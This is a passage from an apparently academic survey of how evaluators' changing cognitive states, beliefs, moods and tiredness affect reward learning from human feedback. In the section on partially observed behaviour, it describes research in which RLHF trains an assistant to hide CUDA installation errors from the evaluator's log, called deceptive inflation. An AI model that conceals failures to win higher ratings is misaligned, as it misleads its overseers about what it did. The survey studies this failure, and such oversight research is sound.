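Their case against correcting the feedback relies partly on *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). In this paper, a person's behaviour results from her reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all her biases. The learner sees only the behaviour, and any reward function is compatible with any behaviour given a suitable planner. A chess player who keeps losing her queen may want to win and plan badly,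 or she may want to lose and plan well. Watching more of her games won't show which is true, because someone with the opposite wants and an exactly reversed planner would make the same moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. The sensible explanation, that she wants to win but makes typical beginner's mistakes, needs a fairly long program because the program has to describe those mistakes. The reversed explanation is hardly any longer, since it needs only two added minus signs. Some absurd explanations are shorter than either, such as that she wants nothing and her planner just produces these moves, or that every move she makes is exactly what she wants at that moment. Someone could contrive a programming language in which the sensible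 explanation came out shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reasonable languages will not have this feature.

They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which it can't get from observation alone. For example, it might assume that people who sit down to play chess usually want to win.

This is not enough if Carroll and colleagues want to rule out correction altogether. Ordinary people can easily see that a beginner wants to win, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share the necessary assumptions. Partial correction also seems to work. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* cites earlier research which found that a learner can do better by modelling the particular ways in which people are irrational than by assuming that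 they are perfectly rational. But if one of the developer's assumptions is wrong, the resulting error will look like a fact about the evaluator.

The alternative is to get flawless feedback in the first place. Philosophers have long imagined an ideal observer whose judgements would be reliable. Brandt's version is fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI system should aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. No developer can put an evaluator in that position, but letting her rest and giving her accurate information will probably improve her feedback.

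So there will very likely always be some gap between the reward function a developer learns and the true one, if a true one exists. Carroll and colleagues also say that nobody has a compelling proposal for closing this gap at scale. They have not proved that nobody ever will, but until someone does, a developer needs a model in which learned reward functions can change, whether or not the person's deepest wants do.

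### Putting θ into the state

A more technical objection is that the DR-MDP is unnecessary, because the state of an ordinary MDP can contain anything, including how tired the evaluator is. One could add θ to the state and use one fixed reward function that gives different rewards for rested and tired evaluators.

When the chatbot gives long answers on both days, the single reward function has to assign a number to Friday's answer. The obvious choice is 0, the answer's worth to her in her cognitive state on Friday, but a system that maximises these moment-by-moment evaluations may do best by making her easier to please. The developer could also use Monday's standard, which makes Friday's answer worth 1. Carroll and colleagues reply that putting θ into the state either commits the developer to one of these choices without argument or leaves the choice open, and so doesn't solve the problem.

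They also think their notation makes the alternatives easier to state, because it separates the standard from the cognitive state the person is in. The separation matters because people care how others treat them in states they aren't currently in. For example, someone may object now to a manipulation she would be happy with afterwards.

Mathematically, though, the objection is correct, and Carroll and colleagues prove this themselves. For any rule that assigns a single number to a complete history of external states, cognitive states and actions, there is an ordinary MDP in which exactly the same policies are best. The state in this MDP contains the entire history so far. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it is the number the rule assigns to the whole history. With Monday's standard as the rule, the chatbot in the example would get nothing on Monday and 2 on Friday. Every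 history earns the same total as under the rule, so the ranking of policies is also the same.

The construction can require a lot of computation. Even with one external state, two cognitive states and two actions, the number of possible histories can quadruple at each step and exceed a million after ten steps. Some rules don't need the whole history. For example, if each day's standard applies to that day's answer, the state only has to include the current θ.

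The reply to the objection still holds despite the theorem, because a developer has to choose a rule before building the MDP. Once developers have decided which evaluations should count, they can do without DR-MDPs, but until then they need some way to compare how evaluators in different cognitive states would judge the same behaviour.

### Where the person ends and the world begins

Anyone who builds a DR-MDP has to sort the relevant facts into s and θ. Carroll and colleagues put what is internal to the person into θ and everything else that matters into s. They acknowledge that learning such a model from data would require deciding firmly where the boundary lies. Some cases are easy. The text of a conversation belongs in s, and the evaluator's memory of it belongs in θ.

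Breakfast is a harder case. If s includes the fact that a woman has already eaten a plate of pancakes, the same reward function can assign a high value to the first plate and a low value to the second, without any change in how she evaluates them. If θ instead includes her appetite, her reward function changes when she eats the first plate. Both models predict that she will refuse the second plate.

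The boundary matters more for beliefs. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a developer could model beliefs separately, for example as part of the state s. But they define influence on the reward by comparing how θ develops with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. If beliefs are in s, a lie that changes only what the evaluator believes doesn't change θ, so it doesn't count as influence. A developer who moved beliefs out of θ to get a purer notion of reward change would therefore need another protection against deception.

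Where the boundary lies also affects how much a developer can learn. Carroll and colleagues sketch a procedure that assumes different people can be in the same cognitive state, and that cognitive states change by the same rules in everyone. The developer groups people by cognitive state, runs reward learning on each group, and estimates the transition rule from records of people moving between states. With enough people and variety, this would recover the whole DR-MDP.

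The procedure requires the developer to know each person's cognitive state, which no instrument measures. The closest attempt that Carroll and colleagues know of is *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by three of them and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Its method infers hidden preferences from users' histories, but the users were simulated, and the method assumes that the logistic model describes how preferences lead to choices.

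Adding features to θ also makes the groups smaller. With just 20 yes-or-no features, there would be more than a million possible cognitive states, and hardly any two evaluators would share one. Leaving features out makes the groups larger, but then people in the same group will differ in ways that affect their ratings.

A system can sometimes respond to θ without an explicit model of it, if s contains enough clues. Carroll and colleagues think that a recommender system's record of what someone has watched and liked probably reveals a good deal about her cognitive state. But when a paid rater judges a chatbot's conversation with someone else, nothing in the conversation is about her. If she was tired when she rated it, her tiredness can affect what the chatbot learns without appearing in its data.

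## Beliefs about what the AI system did and can do

An evaluator rates what she believes the system did, so if she misses a mistake, her rating won't reflect it. Her rating can also depend on what she expects to happen next. For example, a passenger may dislike a shortcut because she doubts the driver can handle the bend at the end. In both cases, the judgement reflects a derived preference, which new information can reverse.

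### Rating behaviour that the evaluator only partly sees

When an AI assistant works on someone's computer, it may run many commands while the user sees only a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF teaches a system when evaluators see so little of its behaviour. They assume a single evaluator whose reward function never changes, so any systematic error in her feedback comes from her beliefs. Their set-up has four ingredients:

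- s is the full sequence of states that the system passes through.
- G(s) is the return of that sequence, which is the total reward it earns by her own standard.
- o is what she sees of it, such as a log file.
- B(s | o) is the probability she gives to each sequence after seeing o.

She can't judge s directly. Instead she judges o by the average return of the sequences that might lie behind it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

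apparent return of o = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

Her choices then follow the logistic model, with apparent returns in place of true ones. A standard learner ignores her beliefs and treats her choices as judgements of what really happened. With unlimited data, it therefore learns the apparent return, and training selects the policy that looks best to her on average.

In one of their examples, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. Once the drivers are in place, the assistant can stop, try to install CUDA and log any error, or try to install it with a command that hides error messages. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the assistant stopped or that it hid a failure. Suppose the evaluator thinks these equally likely:

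| What happens after the drivers go in | True return | What the log shows | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | Success | 11 |
| The assistant stops | 1 | Nothing about CUDA | −2 |
| CUDA fails, with the error logged | −4 | An error | −4 |
| CUDA fails, with the error hidden | −5 | Nothing about CUDA | −2 |

The hidden failure is worth 1 less than the visible one because she dislikes the hiding. The apparent return of −2 is the average of 1 and −5.

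If the installation works half the time, an assistant that logs its errors has a true average of 3.5, and one that hides them has a true average of 3. But the assistant that hides its errors has an apparent average of 4.5, so training selects it. When Lang and colleagues ran this case with a simulated evaluator, the trained policy hid its errors. The evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure that a log showing no errors concealed a failure for logging errors to look better than hiding them.

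They call this failure deceptive inflation. On average, the evaluator overestimates the trained policy by more than she overestimates the truly best policy (1.5 against 0 here), and the trained policy looks better to her.

The opposite failure, overjustification, comes from too much suspicion. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, and she is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping after the drivers is now the best policy and is worth 1, but she values it at −4.4 because its log is silent. Trying to install CUDA and logging the result is worth −2.5 on average, and she values it correctly. Training therefore produces an assistant that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because she rates a logged attempt above a silent log. In general, a policy exhibits overjustification if she underestimates it less than the best policy but it earns a lower true return.

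Lang and colleagues consider cases in which the same events always produce the same observation. They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly best and would reject one that is, the selected policy must show at least one of these two failures when compared with the rejected one.

An evaluator who knew which policy she was watching and reasoned perfectly would not be wrong on average. If she knew that the assistant always tried to install CUDA and always hid errors, she would treat a silent log as proof of failure. So a suspicion of 50% might be reasonable when she starts work but badly wrong once training has changed the assistant.

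Suppose her suspicion is 50% on Monday and rises to 90% by Friday, after a colleague tells her about hidden errors. Given a silent log and one that shows an error, she picks the silent log 88% of the time on Monday and 40% of the time on Friday. A developer using the preference-only model would record that she used to like silent logs and then stopped liking them. But on both days she wanted CUDA installed and wanted to know if the installation failed, so this record wrongly treats Monday's hidden failures as things she wanted at the time.

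### Crediting the behaviour she believed in

In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests that a developer who knew what the evaluators believed could treat their approval as approval of grasping, because that is what they thought they saw.

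To do this, the developer needs a belief model with four parts:

- the features that the evaluator cares about, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball
- a rule for how strongly each feature is really present in any given behaviour
- a rule for how strongly she believes each feature is present, given what she sees
- any restrictions already known on the rewards she might attach to the features.

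The true return is the sum of the actual features, each multiplied by its reward. The human's feedback uses the same rewards but sums over the features she believes are present. The developer infers the rewards from the feedback, then applies them to the actual features.

Lang and Forré work through an example with a simplified robot hand on a two-by-two grid. The hand and a button each occupy one of the four squares. In each episode the system takes three actions, each of which either moves the hand or presses. A press is worth 1 if the hand is on the button's square, and everything else is worth 0. The evaluator watches from below, so she can see which column the hand and the button are in but not which row. When they are in the same column, she can't tell a press on the button from a press on the other square in that column. She considers all episodes that look the same to her equally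 likely.

The developer makes two assumptions about her. One is that she doesn't care which way round the scene is, so that only three arrangements matter: the hand and the button share a square, are on neighbouring squares, or are in diagonally opposite corners. The other is that only presses can earn a reward. This leaves three unknown numbers, the reward for a press in each arrangement, and the developer can find them in order:

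1. In some episodes, what she sees is possible only if the hand pressed from the diagonal corner. Her score for such an episode reveals that a diagonal press is worth 0.
2. Other episodes could contain presses from the diagonal corner or from a neighbouring square. Since the developer already knows what a diagonal press is worth, her score reveals that a press from a neighbouring square is worth 0 too.
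3. The remaining unknown is a press on the button. Suppose an episode contains one press, and she thinks it 50% likely that it hit the button and 50% likely that it hit the square next to it. If she gives the episode 0.5, a press on the button must be worth 1.

A standard learner would give 0.5 to both presses she can't tell apart, and the system would have no reason to move the hand onto the button.

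The assumption that she doesn't care about orientation is essential. A scene and its upside-down mirror image look the same from below, and she considers them equally likely. Without the assumption, the developer could not rule out a reward function that added 1 to the reward for a press in the first scene and subtracted 1 from the reward for a press in the second, because the two changes would cancel in all her feedback. A system trained on that function would favour pressing the wrong square.

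This leads to a general condition that Lang and Forré call completeness. A belief model is complete if any two permitted sets of rewards that would produce the same feedback never differ in the return they give to any possible behaviour. If the model is also accurate, the developer can recover the true return exactly. They prove that a model is complete whenever every combination of features that really occurs can be made by adding and subtracting the combinations that the evaluator believes are present, across everything she sees.

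The evaluator doesn't have to be right about everything. In another of their examples, people judge blocks of code by whether they are valid, simple, and free of syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. If an evaluator never notices a vulnerability, her feedback contains no information about how much she minds them, and even a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits it. One block in which she does notice a vulnerability is enough to show how much she minds them. If she gives 2 to a valid block that seems safe and −3 to one that is the same except for a vulnerability she spots, the vulnerability must be worth −5. If the developer knows that she missed a vulnerability in the first block, the developer can then correct that block's return from 2 to −3.

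Even a developer who knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly may not be able to learn all her preferences from her feedback. In the CUDA example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors, so the developer can't tell from her feedback whether she minds the command when there is no error to hide. When Lang and colleagues gave a learner the exact beliefs of a simulated evaluator who was 50% suspicious, the trained assistant still hid its errors. Knowing the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of their four test cases, but they attributed one of those successes to luck.

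A developer is also unlikely to know all four parts of the model. But Lang and colleagues prove that when feedback does determine the return, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. Lang and Forré show that a developer can use a different model from the true one if it is complete and can reproduce every pairing of return and feedback that the true one allows. They propose building such a model from the internal concepts of a large AI model, but leave testing the idea to future work.

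Suppose someone adds a second camera to the robot experiment, and the evaluators mark down the same videos they had approved. Under a belief model, the two sets of ratings are consistent, because both are evidence that people want the hand to grasp the ball. A developer who modelled the difference as a change of preference would conclude that people had liked a hand in front of a ball and no longer did. Training on the newer ratings would still discourage the behaviour, but the developer would have discarded the earlier ratings' evidence about grasping.

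### What the system can be trusted to do

Evaluators who see everything may still disagree about what the system can do. A self-driving car might reach its destination quickly by a road along the edge of a cliff or slowly by a road further inland. Someone who watches a short clip of each may prefer the cliff road if she thinks the car drives perfectly, and the inland road if she thinks it sometimes drifts.

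*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* models how evaluators' beliefs about what the system can do affect their feedback. The most common approach scores a clip only by the rewards collected in it. A more recent one scores each action by how close it comes to the best possible action, assuming the system will behave perfectly afterwards. The belief-based model replaces perfect behaviour with the policy the evaluator imagines the system will follow after training. It scores each action by its advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the imagined policy would do on average in the same situation. Each clip's total advantage then replaces its reward in the logistic formula.

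Suppose a safe action always yields 0, and a risky one leads to a situation where the system then either wins 1 or loses 1. An evaluator who expects the system to win 80% of the time values the risky action at 0.6 and prefers it. If she expects it to win only 40% of the time, she values the risky action at −0.2 and prefers the safe one.

An evaluator's answers help determine how capable the AI system becomes, so it isn't obvious what she should believe about its capabilities. The paper defines the ideal belief as one that leads her to give the answers that produce the best policy training can achieve. If her estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 5. The proof covers only cases in which choices contain no noise and training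 can set the action for each state separately.

A simulation in a small grid with cliffs gave less consistent results. It varied how often the system acted randomly and how often a simulated evaluator assumed it did. When the system never acted randomly, it earned 7.92 on average if the evaluator knew this, but only 1.71 if she assumed 30% randomness. When it acted randomly half the time, it earned −7.36 if she knew this and −8.45 if she thought it never did. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness, but at the 10% level the system did better when she assumed none.

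The same paper describes a study of whether real people's beliefs affect their choices in this way. The researchers randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group first watched a video of a simulated car that obeyed the traffic laws and successfully overtook a slower car. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The control group watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one over the same route. All the driving in these clips was legal.

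After quality checks and some random removals to balance the groups, 46 people remained in each. For each person, the researchers averaged only the answers about which that person was extremely confident. People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which the researchers call a small effect. It means that if one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the probability that the one who had seen the crash gave the more cautious answers would be 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other did. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

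The study shows fairly well that a short video can change people's choices. It shows less clearly that the video did this by changing their beliefs about the car, since a crash might also frighten people or remind them of accidents. Right after the video, the researchers asked people which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 gave lower safety ratings to the answers from people who had seen the crash. This suggests that their opinion of the car fell, though it doesn't rule out an effect of fear. The quality checks removed 113 of the 259 people, so the result may not hold for less attentive evaluators.

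If a developer treated the difference between the groups as a difference in preference, the car would learn that some people like slow driving. It would keep driving slowly for them after engineers had fixed its steering, even though they no longer had a reason to want this. The researchers instead recommend showing evaluators how the system currently behaves before they rate it. They insist that the examples be representative, because a developer could use the same procedure to hide the system's failures and influence the ratings.

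### Separating goals from expectations

Correcting people's expectations isn't always possible, and sometimes the developer doesn't know the truth either. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, describe a way of learning what someone wants when their expectations may be wrong. They score each clip by its bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = rewards collected in the clip + V(final state)

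V is the evaluator's own estimate of how much reward will come after the clip ends. It doesn't have to be accurate.

In their example, a person wants an agent to reach some treasure quickly, and may believe that the grid wraps around, so that an agent leaving on the left reappears on the right. To put numbers on it, suppose the grid is a row of seven squares with the treasure at the right-hand end. The agent starts on the second square from the left, each step costs 1, and the treasure is worth 10. Clip A shows one step left, and clip B shows two steps right. After clip B, the treasure is three steps away. After clip A, it is six steps away, or only one if the row wraps around:

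| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| She believes the row wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 |
| She believes it doesn't | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 |

If she stops believing that the row wraps around, her preferred clip changes from A to B. Her rewards are the same in both rows of the table, and only her estimate for the left-hand end changes.

Both older methods make mistakes here. If the learner counts only the rewards in each clip, it will predict that everyone prefers A, which has the higher total reward. If it assumes that people's choices reflect correct beliefs about the grid, and its own model of the grid correctly has no wraparound, it will infer from a preference for A that there is a large reward on the left. Recording her change of mind as a change of preference would lead to a similar error, because the system would learn that she used to value the left-hand end for its own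 sake, when she only ever wanted to get to the treasure.

V applies only to the state in which a clip ends, while the reward for an action counts wherever in the clip it occurs. Comparing clips that pass through the left-hand end with clips that stop there can therefore help to separate the rewards from V when learning both from her choices.

Marklund and Van Roy make this precise in their Alignment Theorem, which rests on two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences between possible futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that when she chooses between clips, she imagines a particular continuation of each and picks the clip whose imagined future she prefers. Under these axioms, some reward function and V together reproduce all her choices between clips. In any such pair, the reward function alone represents her preferences between futures.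 Any mistakes about how the world works end up in V, which the developer can discard. They also report simulations in which their method recovered the reward function from choices based on false beliefs.

The second axiom is stronger than it looks, because it requires her to expect that the events of a clip will make no difference in the very long run. This can fail if she thinks some outcomes are permanent, for example that a car will stay forever at its destination or at the bottom of a cliff. The theorem also concerns what she expects to happen after the clip, and assumes she knows what happened in it. If she missed an error in the clip, the learned rewards could still be wrong.

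### Changing how evaluators answer

A developer can also ask people to judge in the way the learner assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a driving game in which each move lowers the score by 1, each coin raises it by 1 and reaching the goal raises it by 50. A player might compare a clip in which the car picks up three coins in three moves but gets no closer to the goal with one in which it makes three moves straight towards the goal and finds no coins. The first clip has the higher total, 0 against −3, but the second shows better decisions, because the goal is worth far more than the coins. The player could prefer either one, depending on how she understands the question.

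Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions, none of which was meant to change what people wanted. In one experiment they showed people a calculation for each clip, either its total reward or how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. In another they trained people to judge clips by one of these measures. In the third they changed only the wording of the question. The judgments of people who saw the calculations or had the training closely followed the measure the researchers were aiming for. The wording had a weaker effect, which was significant only for some measures in some settings.

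Showing people the calculations is impractical because the developer must already know the reward function, which leaves no need to learn it. Training people is more realistic, but when they had to apply their training to a new task, they failed to conform to one of the measures, possibly because they were tired.

The experiments show that people's answers can change even when their preferences and beliefs don't. If a developer rewords the question between Monday and Friday, the player may choose the coins on Monday and the direct route on Friday, even though she wants the goal just as much on both days. A developer who overlooked the effect of the rewording would conclude that she had stopped caring about coins.

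### How AI answers shift beliefs

A chatbot's answers can also change the beliefs that people use to judge it. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured such changes in an experiment with 304 US adults. People judged whether a factual claim was true or, in other trials, whether they agreed with an opinion. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI response, and answered again. They couldn't choose 50, so they always had to take a side.

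Wu and colleagues use two measures. A belief switch occurs when someone crosses the midpoint. Belief shift is the number of points she moves towards the AI's position, and is negative if she moves away. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, and the AI response says it is false. Moving to 55% would be a belief shift of 15 without a switch, while moving to 40% would be a belief shift of 30 with a switch. A study that recorded only which side she took would miss the first change.

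The average shift was 15.4 points for factual claims and 10.9 for opinions. The researchers also varied the wording of the responses while keeping their content the same. Hedged responses moved people by 10.6 points, very confident ones by 13.2, and responses in a neutral tone by 15.6. Responses with more facts, sources and statistics moved people further. A neutral tone made people switch sides more often than a hedged one, but a very confident tone had no significant effect on switching.

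In 9.8% of trials, people misread which side the AI response was on, although they could see the whole response. People who misread it were much more likely to move away from its actual position. So an evaluator can have false beliefs about what a chatbot did even when nothing is hidden from her. Lang and Forré's belief models also allow for this.

Some of the measured shift may have other causes. Everyone saw an AI response before answering again, so the experiment can't show how far people would have moved if the researchers had asked them twice without showing one. Some people may also have moved the slider because they thought the researchers expected it. But these explanations don't account for the differences between tones, since the same people saw every tone.

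The shifts on factual claims are changes of belief almost by definition. The shifts on opinions are harder to interpret. If someone comes to agree that a policy is fair, she may have learned something about its effects, or she may have started to care more about the people it helps. The scale gives the same number in both cases. Suppose an AI response persuades her with a false statistic, and she then asks the system to help her campaign for the policy. If the developer has recorded the change as a new preference, the system will help without checking the statistic. Recording it as a new belief gives the system a reason to correct the error first, and she may then no longer want the policy.

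## Moods, bodily states and tiredness

People with phobias usually know that the thing they fear is harmless but still avoid it, so correcting their beliefs wouldn't help. An evaluator's feelings can likewise change her ratings without changing her beliefs. For example, someone who is terrified of flying may mark down a travel assistant for suggesting a flight, even though she knows that flying is safer than driving.

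### Visceral factors and tastes

*Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) groups hunger, pain, moods, emotions and drug cravings together as visceral factors. Each feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and changes how much a person wants other things. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive. Strong visceral factors also narrow people's attention. A very hungry person cares less about things other than food, about later meals and about other people.

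One could simply say that a hungry person's tastes have changed. Loewenstein grants that this would work mathematically, but he gives four reasons to keep visceral factors separate from tastes:

- A visceral factor makes a person better or worse off even if everything she consumes stays the same. Being calm is obviously better than being terrified, while it is a philosophical question whether someone would be better off with different tastes.
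- It rises and falls predictably with her circumstances, such as how long ago she ate, and it leaves no permanent change in how she tends to behave.
- It usually changes faster than tastes do.
- It depends on the chemical regulation of the body, whereas tastes consist of stored information about how desirable different things are.

The separation is imperfect. As Loewenstein points out, a taste for barbecued chicken may be why the smell of a barbecue makes someone hungry, and eating the chicken then strengthens the taste. Grief can last for years, so it fits the second and third points less well than hunger does. Kanwal and Tran don't make the separation. They list hunger and arousal among the things that change preferences, because these states alter how impatient people are and how they evaluate risk.

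This disagreement is partly about words, but the first of Loewenstein's reasons affects what an AI system should do. If an evaluator's fear is only a new taste for cautious answers, the system only needs to give her cautious answers, but if the fear also makes her worse off, there is also a reason to help her become less afraid.

People handle mild visceral factors fairly sensibly, for instance by leaving work early when they are a little sleepy. As the feeling gets stronger, their actions move further from what they think is in their interest. Loewenstein retells the case of a former heroin user who, after a long break, rushed out to find the drug although he knew at the time that this was disastrous for him. At the extreme, people hardly make a decision, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel.

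### The hot-cold empathy gap

Psychologists call a person "hot" when a visceral factor is affecting her strongly and "cold" when it isn't. People in one state have difficulty appreciating how they would feel and act in the other, a difficulty known as the hot-cold empathy gap.

Loewenstein illustrates the hot-cold empathy gap with a study in which a researcher asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. Most said they would rather do without it, but most of them reversed their decision once they were in labour and in pain. If the cause were ordinary impatience, which often leads people to abandon a plan as the unpleasant part gets close, some women should have changed their minds shortly before labour, but none did. Women who had given birth before also reversed their decision, so having felt the pain had not taught them how much it would matter to them. *fMRI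 evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* reports that other researchers have found similar gaps for thirst, embarrassment and cigarette cravings.

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, give a formula for mistakes of this kind. They write u(c, s) for the utility that a person gets from c when she is in state s. Suppose she is now in state s′ and tries to predict what c will be worth to her later, when she will be in state s. Her prediction is a weighted mix of the two:

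predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 she predicts correctly, and at 1 she expects to feel exactly as she does now. In between, she gets the direction of the change right but underestimates its size, an error called projection bias.

Suppose a chatbot asks a tired evaluator on Friday evening how long its answers should be on Monday, when she will be rested. A long answer is worth 8 to her when she is rested and 2 when she is tired, and a short one is always worth 5, so she should ask for long answers. If α is 0.4, she predicts that a long answer will be worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 and asks for long ones. If α is 0.6, her prediction falls to 4.4 and she asks for short ones, each of which will be worth 3 less to her on Monday than a long one. So a developer can't remove the influence of tiredness just by asking a tired person what she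 will want when she is rested.

A developer who knew α could correct the mistake. If α is 0.4, the prediction is 5.6 and the present value is 2, then the true value on Monday is (5.6 − 0.8) / 0.6 = 8. However, Loewenstein and colleagues warn that a single α for all states is too simple, because it implies that people are equally bad at predicting the effects of thirst and of cocaine addiction.

They also note that the model changes little depending on which of two mistakes the person is making. She may forget that she will be rested on Monday, or she may know it and fail to appreciate how different long answers will seem. Only the first mistake is a false belief about her future condition. Telling her that she will have slept by then won't correct the second, which is closer to a failure of imagination.

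### Choosing next week's snack

In *Predicting Hunger*, a classic test of the empathy gap, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered a week later. They could choose a healthy snack (an apple or a banana) or an unhealthy one (crisps, nuts or a chocolate bar). Half of them chose late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and half chose just after lunch. Within each group, half knew the snack would come late in the afternoon and half knew it would come after lunch.

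These are the shares who picked an unhealthy snack, as Loewenstein and colleagues report them:

| | Snack due when hungry | Snack due after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Just had lunch when choosing | 56% | 26% |

In both rows, more people picked an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be hungry, so they took their future hunger into account. But their present hunger also affected the choice, although it would have passed long before the snack arrived. If we treat the shares as utilities, the hungry people choosing for after lunch behaved as if α were about 0.3, and the people who had just eaten and were choosing for a hungry afternoon behaved as if it were about 0.4.

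Hunger varied only with the time of day, and people are also more tired late in the afternoon than just after lunch. Tiredness may therefore explain part of the difference between the rows.

Read and van Leeuwen let people change their minds when the snacks arrived, and far more took an unhealthy snack than had chosen one in advance. The researchers had predicted this because people give extra weight to immediate pleasure. An evaluator's reaction to an answer in front of her can therefore differ from what she asked for last week, even if she was equally hungry, tired or anxious on both days.

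Projection bias can do lasting harm when a choice is easy to make and hard to undo. Loewenstein and colleagues show that a shopper with many chances to buy something will tend to buy too much, because one day of unusual enthusiasm is enough to make her buy it and she can't easily return it. Permanent settings in an AI assistant could cause the same problem. If an anxious user can switch on extra warnings on any bad evening and rarely thinks to switch them off on good days, she will have more warnings than she wants most of the time.

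### Evidence on mood and tiredness

The evidence for an effect of everyday moods is weaker than that for hunger and pain. Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*, telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer first drew their attention to the weather. The usual explanation is that people consult their mood when they judge their lives, and discount it once they notice where it came from.

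In *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, Lucas and Lawless (2013) looked for the same pattern in survey answers from more than a million Americans. Most weather conditions were unrelated to life satisfaction, and the few effects they found were very small. The weather may hardly affect people's moods, so moods could still affect judgements. But the original study is poor evidence that gloomy weather noticeably distorts ratings.

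Tiredness has a clearer effect on how much people want to work. In *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2021), people did either a little or a lot of a tedious task and then said how willing they were to continue. Those tired from doing a lot were less willing. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, 100 people chose over seven weeks how many dull transcription tasks to do for various wages. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was set for any future date. The study also found evidence of projection bias.

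Rating chatbot answers for hours is also tedious, so the same effects could well occur there. But these experiments measured how much work people wanted to do, not how they judged what they were shown, so it is still only a hypothesis that strain affects ratings.

If tiredness affects ratings, it could do so in at least three ways. A tired evaluator may find reading harder, and so prefer short answers. She may miss errors she would have caught in the morning, and so have false beliefs about what she is rating. Or she may take less care. In the logistic model, carelessness means a lower rationality parameter β, which moves the probability of each choice closer to 50% but can't change which answer she is more likely to pick. Carelessness alone therefore can't explain why an evaluator picks long answers 73% of the time on Monday but 27% on Friday.

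The order of questions may also matter. According to Loewenstein, lawyers who question a witness before a trial ask for background information first. They leave the damaging questions until the witness is tired and more likely to make mistakes or concede something just to get it over with. A developer who always puts the hardest comparisons at the end of a shift could get the same effect by accident.

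### A model in which hunger changes priorities

*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) models a passing state as a change in how much weight an agent gives each of its values. In the paper's opening example, a person queuing for food at first cares about fairness and waits patiently. As hunger grows and time runs out, getting food matters more, until the person finds reasons to push in.

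Suppose, for example, that waiting scores 1 for fairness and −1 for energy, while pushing in scores −1 for fairness and 1 for energy. With weights of 0.7 on fairness and 0.3 on energy, waiting scores 0.4 overall and pushing in scores −0.4. If hunger swaps the weights, the overall scores swap too. This model resembles Dietrich and List's account, in which different properties of the options motivate a person at different times, except that here a property can matter more or less rather than either counting or not.

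Cao and colleagues built a software agent that sets its own weights. At each step, it generates several candidate sets of weights from its last few observations, then acts on the set that it predicts will give the highest weighted score. Training also discourages the agent from giving weight to goals it can't currently achieve. This may be a sensible way to complete a task, but it is an odd model of hunger, because a hungry person still wants food when none is available.

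The tests used a simulated queue, a maze and a simulated running robot. In the first two, sudden events made energy scarcer, deadlines tighter or the route more dangerous. The agent got its food in 40% of the queue trials, compared with 25% for the best of the main alternatives. In the maze it reached the goal 59% of the time, while the alternatives almost never did.

In another comparison, an agent rewarded only for success succeeded slightly more often, 47% of the time in the queue and 61% in the maze, but earned much less on average across all the objectives. Its goal never changed, yet it coped with scarcity and deadlines. So an agent that pushes in when its energy is low may have changed its priorities, or it may have kept the same priority and pushed in because waiting no longer served it. Stigler and Becker would give the second explanation for a hungry person's behaviour. The tests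 used no human data, so they can't show which explanation is true of people.

### Noise, welfare or part of what she wants

A developer who suspects that fear or grief has affected a rating can treat the effect as noise to remove, as information about how the evaluator is doing, or as part of what the evaluator wants.

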